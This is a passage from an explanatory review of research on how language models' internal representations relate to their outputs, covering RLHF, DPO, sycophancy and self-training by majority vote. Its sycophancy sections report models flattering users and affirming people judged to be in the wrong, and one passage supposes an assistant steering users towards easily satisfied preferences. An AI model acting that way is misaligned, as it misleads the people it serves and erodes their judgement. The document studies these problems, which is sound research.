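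Networks can also have similar representations but compute different functions. When Braun and colleagues used regression to predict one network's activations from another's, the score depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had found, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

Good performance on new data doesn't narrow the choice of representation, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs, because both depend only on the overall function from input to output. Robustness to noise in the weights does narrow it. Errors in the readout weights do more damage when activations are large, and errors in the input weights do more damage when readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error grows with

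$$\lVert H \rVert^2 + \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $H$ holds all the hidden vectors and each term is a sum of squares. For the three diseases, this comes to 4 + 2 = 6 in the original model and about 203 in the stretched one. All the networks that minimise the sum have the same table of similarities between items, which the training data determine.

Braun and colleagues suggest that this could explain why separately trained networks often resemble one another, since common training methods favour small weights. Such networks may still not resemble people. For scores of 1, 1 and 2, the smallest possible sum is about 4.9, and a network reaches it by giving heart attack and eczema the same vector, because they have the same score. Small weights bring a representation closer to the structure of the task, which may not require the distinctions that people make.

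### When the outputs do constrain the representation

A language model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary carry much more information than the text it produces. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), the starting point is a theorem about how far these probabilities determine the last layer. If $f(x)$ is the final vector for a context $x$ and $g(y)$ is the readout's vector for token $y$, then

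$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

for any reference token $y_0$. Each token supplies one linear equation about $f(x)$. With enough independent equations, the probabilities and the readout together determine $f(x)$ completely. Two models that give exactly the same probabilities in every context must therefore have final vectors related by a single invertible matrix, $f(x) = A f'(x)$.

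The theorem assumes "diversity", meaning that the final vectors and the differences between readout vectors each span the whole space. This condition is easy to satisfy when the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens.

The matrix $A$ can still stretch the space, as in the disease example. Exact equality of probabilities would preserve any concept that a linear probe can read, including a direction for honesty, but not necessarily the distances that make a representation human-similar. Comparisons with people cannot establish such equality, because nobody can obtain a person's probability for every possible next word.

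Real models are never exactly equal, and approximate equality turns out to guarantee much less. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p') = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

averaged over contexts. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that agreed on the most likely token but arranged the tokens differently in space. As they lengthened the readout vectors, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when each set of vectors is a linear function of the other, stayed at about 0.001.

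The construction works because the formula weights each token by its probability. When both models are almost certain of the same token, their disagreements about the other tokens barely count, even though those disagreements reflect the layout of the representation space. Nielsen and colleagues point out that this often happens in language, where only a few next tokens may be plausible. Pretraining doesn't prevent this mismatch between behaviour and representations, because two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have very different representations.

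They also trained an image classifier twice on the same data. The "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other, although the test losses were similar (1.19 and 1.18). This example doesn't directly illustrate the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was above 1.

A stricter measure does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared the scores that models compute before converting them into probabilities. If $d$ is the root-mean-square distance between two models' score vectors and $m$ is the number of dimensions in the representation, then

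$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

Here $\mu_m$, the $m$-th largest eigenvalue of the scores' covariance matrix, measures how much the scores vary along the weakest of the representation's $m$ directions. A small KL divergence also limits $d$, but only if every token's probability is at least some minimum $\tau$. The limit is then $d^2 \leq (4\log^2\tau/\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would then allow a $d^2$ of more than 2,000, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee.

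The difference matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to match a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained students on bird images, using a teacher whose activations encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained with KL divergence named the class at least as accurately as the teacher, but a linear probe could recover the attributes from their activations only slightly more often than chance. When students instead minimised the absolute differences between their scores and the teacher's, the probe's accuracy came within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher's activations. These students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the first group, so part of their advantage may come from having learned to match the teacher better.

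This work has three main limits when applied to language models. The theorems cover only the last layer, and nobody has an equivalent result for the middle layers, where researchers usually look for concepts. The experiments used synthetic data and images rather than text. Finally, the theorems describe what can happen, but training may favour similar solutions. In the 2025 experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

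### What a model learns next

Two models with identical outputs can generalise very differently from the same example. Suppose the original and stretched disease models both learn a new property, the need for urgent care, from a single example in which angina should score 1. The representations stay fixed, and each model gets the smallest new readout that fits the example. In the original model, this readout is (0.5, 0.5), which gives heart attack and eczema a score of 0.5 each. In the stretched model, heart attack scores 0.99 and eczema 0.01. Only the stretched model generalises as a clinician would, since the original rates eczema as urgent as a heart attack.

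How a network is organised internally may also limit what it can learn. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of variations. The other has the same architecture, but the researchers trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the finished picture.

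The two networks draw effectively identical pictures but represent them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can make the skull open its mouth or wink. The trained network has no symmetric representation until its output layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled" because it splits one concept into separate pieces and mixes them with unrelated concepts. They argue that such a network would struggle to learn to draw a second face because it would have to learn each side separately.

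That is plausible, but changing weights by hand is not the same as training a network on a new face. The extension to language models is a hypothesis, which Kumar and colleagues support mainly by analogy. In one of their examples, GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong all three times when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as proof that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two sums. But it might have used one procedure for addition and sometimes misread the quantities, and behaviour alone can't settle which, for the reason given in the readout argument. Newer models make fewer such errors, so the hypothesis is harder to test from their outputs.

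### Learning human values from feedback

If representations influence how feedback generalises, a model that groups actions as people do should learn people's values from less feedback. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and asked people to rate how moral each one was from 0 to 100. People also judged how similar the actions were to one another.

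A simple learning algorithm then had to discover the ratings by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps it chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to people's rating of it. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 with no further learning. Its representation was a fixed table of similarities between actions, which came from one of a range of language models, mostly text-embedding models. The algorithm learned only how to turn similarities into ratings. One version, kernel regression, predicts the ratings of new actions as

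$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where $y$ holds the known ratings, $K$ the similarities among the rated actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between rated and new actions. If stealing sweets gets a low rating, similar actions will get low predictions before the algorithm has tried them.

The researchers used RSA to score how well each table matched the human similarity judgements. The results below show how this match correlated with performance on the morality task. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which nine language models chose the actions themselves, using a written list of past choices and rewards.

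| Setting | Correlation with reward | Correlation with number of immoral actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithm, while learning | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Simple algorithm, new actions | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Language models choosing from text | 0.10 | −0.16 |

The evidence on generalisation is strong. More human-like tables led to better choices among new actions for morality and for eight of the nine other qualities tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, and Wynn and colleagues attribute this to differences in people's abilities. As their theory predicts, the similarities between old and new actions mattered most. When they measured the match on those pairs alone, its correlation with reward for new actions rose from 0.63 to 0.77.

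The evidence that human-like representations make learning itself safer is mixed. Wynn and colleagues claim that they do, but algorithms with more human-like tables took slightly more immoral actions while learning about morality (a correlation of 0.14). The same happened for compassion, integrity and loyalty.

Correlations across language models could have another cause, such as better models being both more similar to humans and more useful. To test this, Wynn and colleagues blended each embedding model's similarity table with the human table in increasing proportions. As the human share grew, every model improved on every measure. This was the closest they came to a causal test, though the blending also gave the algorithm human judgements about the very actions it had to rate. When they replaced the moral ratings with the number of characters in each description as a control, the human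 table was no longer the best choice, so human similarity helps with learning what people think of actions but not with every task.

The experiment with language models is closer to how people use AI, and its effects were tiny. The correlation of 0.10 with reward corresponds to about 1% of the variation, and the correlation of −0.16 with immoral actions to under 3%. Most of the models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, averaged less than one immoral action during the whole learning period, so there was little variation to explain. Wynn and colleagues attribute these low counts to the models' extensive training on human preferences. The results therefore can't show how much human-similar representations help once a model has had such training. The researchers call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values.

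Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models on tasks that gave them only a few examples to learn from. The models whose representations were most or least similar to those of humans learned well, while those in between did worse. The most similar models also coped better with misleading images and with changes in the type of image.

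Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data. "Sufficient" describes a tendency among existing models rather than a logical guarantee, since the wrong readout can spoil any representation. If the U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning is causal, making a very unhuman model slightly more human-like could make it learn worse. Wynn and colleagues' theory predicts no such dip, but their algorithm had to learn human judgements, and human similarities are directly relevant to that task. Recognising objects doesn't depend on human opinion in the same way, and a model can do it well with a representation very different from people's.

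### Internal matches that don't show in the output

Section 2 described a small model whose activations matched people's choices while its written answers were no better than chance. Two studies from 2026 found other mismatches between a model's activations and its text by intervening in the model or changing its instructions.

In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a question about a dead sourdough starter as a terse, deadpan nurse. At every layer, a transformer computes vectors called keys and values for each token, and attention uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced these vectors with ones from a run in which the model played Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding course. They then measured how much closer the value vectors had moved to the Priya run than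 to the nurse run, and counted words and phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no".

| Layers replaced | Shift towards Priya in those layers | Priya's expressions per 100 words | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.91 | 0.3 | fluent, still the nurse |
| 9–20 | 0.89 | 15.5 | varied, in Priya's style |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | 10.5 | very repetitive |
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | 24.8 | Priya's style, but repetitive |

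The internal shifts are similar, but the texts are not. The shifts are expected, because the researchers had copied the vectors into those layers. A separate measurement at layer 28, near the end of the model, is more informative. In the last three cases, the activations at that layer moved almost equally far towards Priya, even though the text ranged from varied to very repetitive. In the first case, they stayed on the nurse's side, so the match in the early layers did not carry through to the part of the model that produces the text.

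The representation still determined the output probabilities, because the readout was the same throughout and identical final vectors would have given identical probabilities. The final vectors must therefore have differed in ways that the similarity score missed. The score could easily miss such differences because at layer 28 it used only ten of 4,096 dimensions. A similarity score can thus leave out the differences that affect behaviour. The study is small, with one model, one pair of characters, one question and ten answers per condition. Hesitations such as "um" may also become more common when text merely degrades, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

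*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* examines the opposite case, in which a concept is active internally but absent from the output. Its experiments covered 17 concepts, such as knives, passwords and self-harm. Llama-3.1-8B named the concept in 48% of its responses when asked to include it, in 10% when the prompt didn't refer to it, and never when told to avoid it. Yet probes detected the concept in the activations much more readily when the model was told to avoid it than when the prompt didn't refer to it, though less readily than when the model was asked to include it.

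Part of this is unsurprising, since an instruction not to mention knives contains the word "knives", and the activations for the instruction will reflect that. But the effect also appeared when the instruction only described the concept, and it did so in Mistral and Gemma models as well. Responses written under a prohibition were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than responses to neutral prompts, by 0.012 on a measure of semantic similarity. The experiments don't show whether the internal representation caused that difference.

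Whether the gap is a failure depends on the specification. A model may need to represent a forbidden concept to avoid it, much as an editor needs to know which words a style guide bans. Requiring the concept to be absent from the activations might then make the model worse at following the instruction. But if the aim is to prevent a determined user from extracting dangerous knowledge, a concept that remains in the activations is a weakness, because a different prompt might bring it into the output.

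## How does training on preferences align behaviour?

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people choose when they compare two, and less likely to give the kinds they reject. Developers don't have to write down what makes an answer good, but the model also learns whatever else sways people's choices, such as liking to be told they are right.

### From comparisons to a reward model

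Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from an instruction-tuned model. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

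$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The reward model's score for an answer is $r(x, y)$, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the rater has a 73% chance of preferring the first answer. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

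Developers fit the reward model by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. With rewards of 2 and 1, this loss is 0.31 when the first answer wins and 1.31 when it loses. If 73% of raters choose the first answer, the average loss is lowest when the rewards differ by exactly 1.

### Training the model on the reward

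Developers then adjust the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, which is the product of its probabilities for each token. The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the model. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence between the model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring answer, which might be a strange one that the reward model scores too highly.

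This objective has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to analyse what the training does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal trained model is therefore a reweighted version of the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives only two answers, each half the time, with rewards of 2 and 1. The better answer's probability rises to 73% if $\beta$ is 1, to 88% if $\beta$ is 0.5, and to 99.995% if $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the model.

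### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above expresses the reward in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the comparisons:

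$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right]$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the winning answer, relative to the losing one. It plays the role of the difference in rewards. For the two answers above, with $\beta$ at 0.5:

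| | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after training | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Log of the ratio | 0.57 | −1.43 |

The logs differ by 2, so the margin is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the loss is 0.31, the same as for rewards of 2 and 1. Before training, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

A margin of 1 minimises the loss only if raters split 73 to 27. If every comparison favours the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however far the model drifts. This can easily happen because many datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers.

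### How preference training reaches the representations

The DPO loss depends only on output probabilities and the constant $\beta$. RLHF also depends only on outputs, since the reward model scores finished text and the penalty compares output probabilities. Two models with identical output probabilities therefore get identical scores, even if their representations differ in the ways section 3 described. The penalty also doesn't keep the activations close to those of the starting model.

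Training still changes the representations, because it adjusts the weights that produce them. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 at a margin of 1, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less influence. For a single token $y$, the effect on the final vector $h$ is easy to work out. Leaving aside the rescaling before the readout,

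$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial h} = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the readout's vector for token $k$ and $p_k$ is that token's probability. Making a token more likely therefore moves $h$ towards that token's readout vector and away from the average one. The same calculation, carried backwards, changes the earlier layers.

But changing the readout could also make the token more likely, and the loss doesn't specify how much of the increase should come from the readout. The result depends heavily on the starting model, since training begins with its weights and changes them in small steps. Features that the model already has are probably the easiest to reuse. If the preferred answers are both true and pleasant to read, the loss can't determine whether the model comes to rely on a representation of truth or of pleasantness.

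### Why people reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and now-old versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

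The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the affirming model:

- felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale (25%)
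- were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (10%)
- rated the answers about 9% higher in quality
- were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

Training a model on these ratings would have rewarded the answers that made people less willing to reconcile. The experiment had no neutral condition, so some of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. Nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts, either. The other two experiments give stronger evidence that affirmation misled people, because participants imagined themselves in situations that the forum had judged. The effects in those experiments were also larger.

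### From ratings to a sycophantic model

Shapira and colleagues show when such a bias in ratings makes a model more sycophantic. The solution given above multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the model agrees with a false belief more often after training when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. With rewards of 2 for agreeing and 1 for correcting, and $\beta$ at 1, a model that agrees half the time ends up agreeing 73% of the time, while one that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%.

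Raters can choose the agreeing answer most of the time without producing the bias, because strong rejections count for more in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 1% do because the answer is outrageous. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average reward for agreeing is slightly lower than for correcting.

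Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Reward models therefore discourage sycophancy more often than they encourage it, at least on factual questions.

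One proposed fix is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, subtracting 1 would remove the advantage of agreeing. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, which could be a probe on the model's activations.

Raters also favour agreement less than the usual explanation assumes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three large sets of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

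| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three sets, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. A model trained on such data could still learn to favour agreement in general. The large figure for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence for the conjecture.

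In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation more directly by measuring sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores, in per cent, after instruction tuning and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 53 → 48 | 61 → 64 | 51 → 45 |
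| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 92 → 92 | 80 → 82 | 85 → 92 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 77 → 74 | 84 → 88 | 75 → 74 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but most of the sycophancy was present before this stage. The base models sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time, and the scores for opinions and advice had risen in all three models by the end of instruction tuning. In SmolLM3, most of the rise for opinions came during mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and instruction tuning.

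This doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. Other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the instruction data, and they may have passed on sycophancy they had learned from raters. Yang and colleagues also extracted a direction for sycophancy from each model's activations and found that preferred answers lay further along it than rejected ones in all three preference datasets. The models they tested are also much smaller than leading ones. Still, Shapira and colleagues' analysis predicts such mixed results, because the effect of preference training depends on which answers the reward favours and how the model behaved beforehand.

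Sycophancy can also have causes other than raters' preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the data are neutral, depending on which model generated the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

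### Hard work and divided raters

Raters can reward only what they can notice. If a correct proof and a subtly wrong one look equally good to them, their choices don't show which is correct. If they prefer the one that sounds more confident, the reward model will learn to reward confidence. Paying raters to spend longer, or hiring experts, helps only until the work becomes too hard for the experts too. Some developers instead use judgements by AI systems (see section 6).

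Disagreement among raters causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, perhaps because they have different values. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a difference in reward of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that started out giving each answer half the time will give A 98% of the time after training. Its answers no longer reflect how divided the raters were.

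### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for, even if developers could measure them perfectly.

Their central claim is that people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values. A preference only ranks two options. Someone might choose an answer because it is honest, kind or short, and a developer who doesn't know which can't tell what that person would want in a new situation.

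Representing preferences with a single reward number also requires that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may be unable to rank these options without considering them equally good. If they were equally good, adding a small bonus such as a free flight to one of them should decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish between options that a person can't rank and options that they consider equally good.

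Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. An assistant might satisfy its user by steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that measuring only whether preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

Finally, the preferences people report depend on what they are asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but whether developers should offer one is a different question.

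Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, one that would put a person's values above their immediate requests, help them think through a hard choice without making it for them, and take other people's interests into account.

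One reply is that preferences are still the best available evidence of what people need, because nobody can observe needs directly and people know things about their own lives that developers don't. A standard for good assistants would also have to come from human judgement, and asking people which of two answers better meets the standard is a practical way to collect that judgement. The paper concedes much of this. It notes that raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their preferences "merely serve as data" for learning those standards. It also accepts reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh cost against quality.

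Even if both sides accept that preferences are evidence, the standard training objectives do not treat them that way. They fit the raters' choices as they stand, biases included. Treating the choices as evidence would mean correcting for known biases, as Shapira and colleagues' penalty does, or checking the choices against other information, such as whether a patient was still glad of the advice a month later. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that ratings are least reliable when what people like differs from what helps them, which is when an assistant most needs guidance. Preferences may be the best evidence when nothing else is available, but the case for relying on them is weaker when developers can check outcomes directly.

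### What people approve of and what people do

Training a model to produce answers people approve of could make it worse at predicting how people behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* tested this on 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The data were 10,050 decisions people made in four kinds of repeated game: bargaining over a sum of money, deciding whether to trust a seller, negotiating a price, and matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time.

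The researchers gave each model the rules and history of the game, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision. They judged the better model in each pair to be the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions. They excluded pairs if either model assigned too little probability to valid decisions or if neither model predicted people well. They also tested one-shot matrix games and choices between lotteries.

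| Setting | Pairs where the base model was better | Pairs where the post-trained model was better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Trusting a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices better than post-trained models in 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games, and were still ahead by about five to one when both models received the prompt in the same format. The difference seems to come from the history of play. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model was better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32, but from the second round on, the base model was better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4. By then, people are reacting to how the other player has treated them, and some retaliate.

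The study's explanation is that raters approve of fair and cooperative behaviour, so training on their judgements makes bluffing and retaliation less probable in the model than they are among real people. The reweighting formula shows how this could happen. But the study measured agreement with the Nash equilibrium, not approval. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The average correlation between the equilibrium and the models' predictions for one-shot games was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. People don't always approve of equilibrium play, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma means betraying the other player. Post-training may instead have made the models better at giving textbook answers.

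The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning. The people in the repeated games were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, so they may have behaved differently from how they would with other people.

For a medical assistant, a bias towards what people approve of is mostly welcome, because a hospital wants advice that a good doctor would endorse. It could be a drawback when the assistant has to predict what a patient will actually do, such as whether they will finish a course of antibiotics once they feel better.

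## How can a model be aligned by its own judgements or by imitation?

Developers can have a model vote on, criticise and correct its own outputs and then train it on the results, or they can train it to copy another model, called the teacher. Both approaches replace many of the human labels that preference training needs. Training on a model's own judgements mostly strengthens what the model already tends to say, whether right or wrong. Imitation can pass on the teacher's faults along with its skills, though the model being trained sometimes ends up better than the teacher.

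### Where the signal comes from

*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that reduce the need for human labels. These labels are expensive, and become more so as models improve because fewer people can write better answers than the model does. People also judge answers less reliably as the work gets harder (section 4). The survey sorts the methods by the source of the alignment signal.

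| Source | What supplies the signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias | The model itself, given an assumption about what it does well | Training on the answer it gives most often |
| Behaviour imitation | Another model's outputs, which the model copies | Training on a stronger model's answers |
| Model feedback | Another model's assessment of the outputs | A reward model's score |
| Environment feedback | The results of acting in the world or in software | Running code against tests |

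Section 6 covers the last two. The table classifies ways of training behaviour and does not describe what each method does to a model's activations. The survey uses "alignment" for any post-training that makes a model more helpful, so many of its examples are about improving a model's mathematics.

Cao and colleagues also use "inductive bias" in an unusual sense. Their five "inductive biases" are assumptions that researchers make about language models, such as that a confident answer is more likely to be correct. These assumptions justify using a model's output as a training signal, but they don't directly constrain its representations. The term normally means an assumption or constraint that makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Architecture and training method supply such biases, which together with the data shape what a network represents. In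 section 3, for instance, a bias towards small weights led a network to give heart attack and eczema the same vector. Some researchers choose the bias deliberately, by building architectures around named concepts (section 8).

### Confidence as a sign of correctness

Pretrained models are often well calibrated, meaning the answers they assign higher probability are more often right. Self-consistency voting relies on this. The model works through a question several times, and the software keeps the most common final answer.

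Suppose a hospital's assistant has to say whether two drugs are safe to take together, yes or no. If each of five independent samples is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

| Each sample is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 68% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 2% |

Voting adds no information about the drugs. It strengthens whatever the model already tends to believe.

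Developers can make the effect permanent by rewarding answers that match the majority. With a reward of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the reweighting formula from section 4 multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ in each round. If $\beta$ is 1, a majority answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and then 97%. If that answer is wrong, the correct answer falls from 40% to 3% over the same three rounds. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and every round makes it more likely. Real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round.

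This analysis treats each question separately, and it can't explain why training on votes often works so well. One such method raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on a standard mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only strengthened the existing majority answer to each question, the vote's accuracy would not have improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. Each training step changes weights that all questions share, and a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Errors that push the weights in unrelated directions largely cancel out across a batch, while correct rewards reinforce one another. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards is wrong at random, the expected update is

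$$(1 - 2\varepsilon) \times \text{the update from correct rewards}$$

When 30% of rewards are wrong, the update is 40% of the size it would be with correct rewards, but its direction is the same. In all five models tested, the expected update from majority votes had the same direction as the one from correct answers, within measurement error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, and the researchers calculated that the update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

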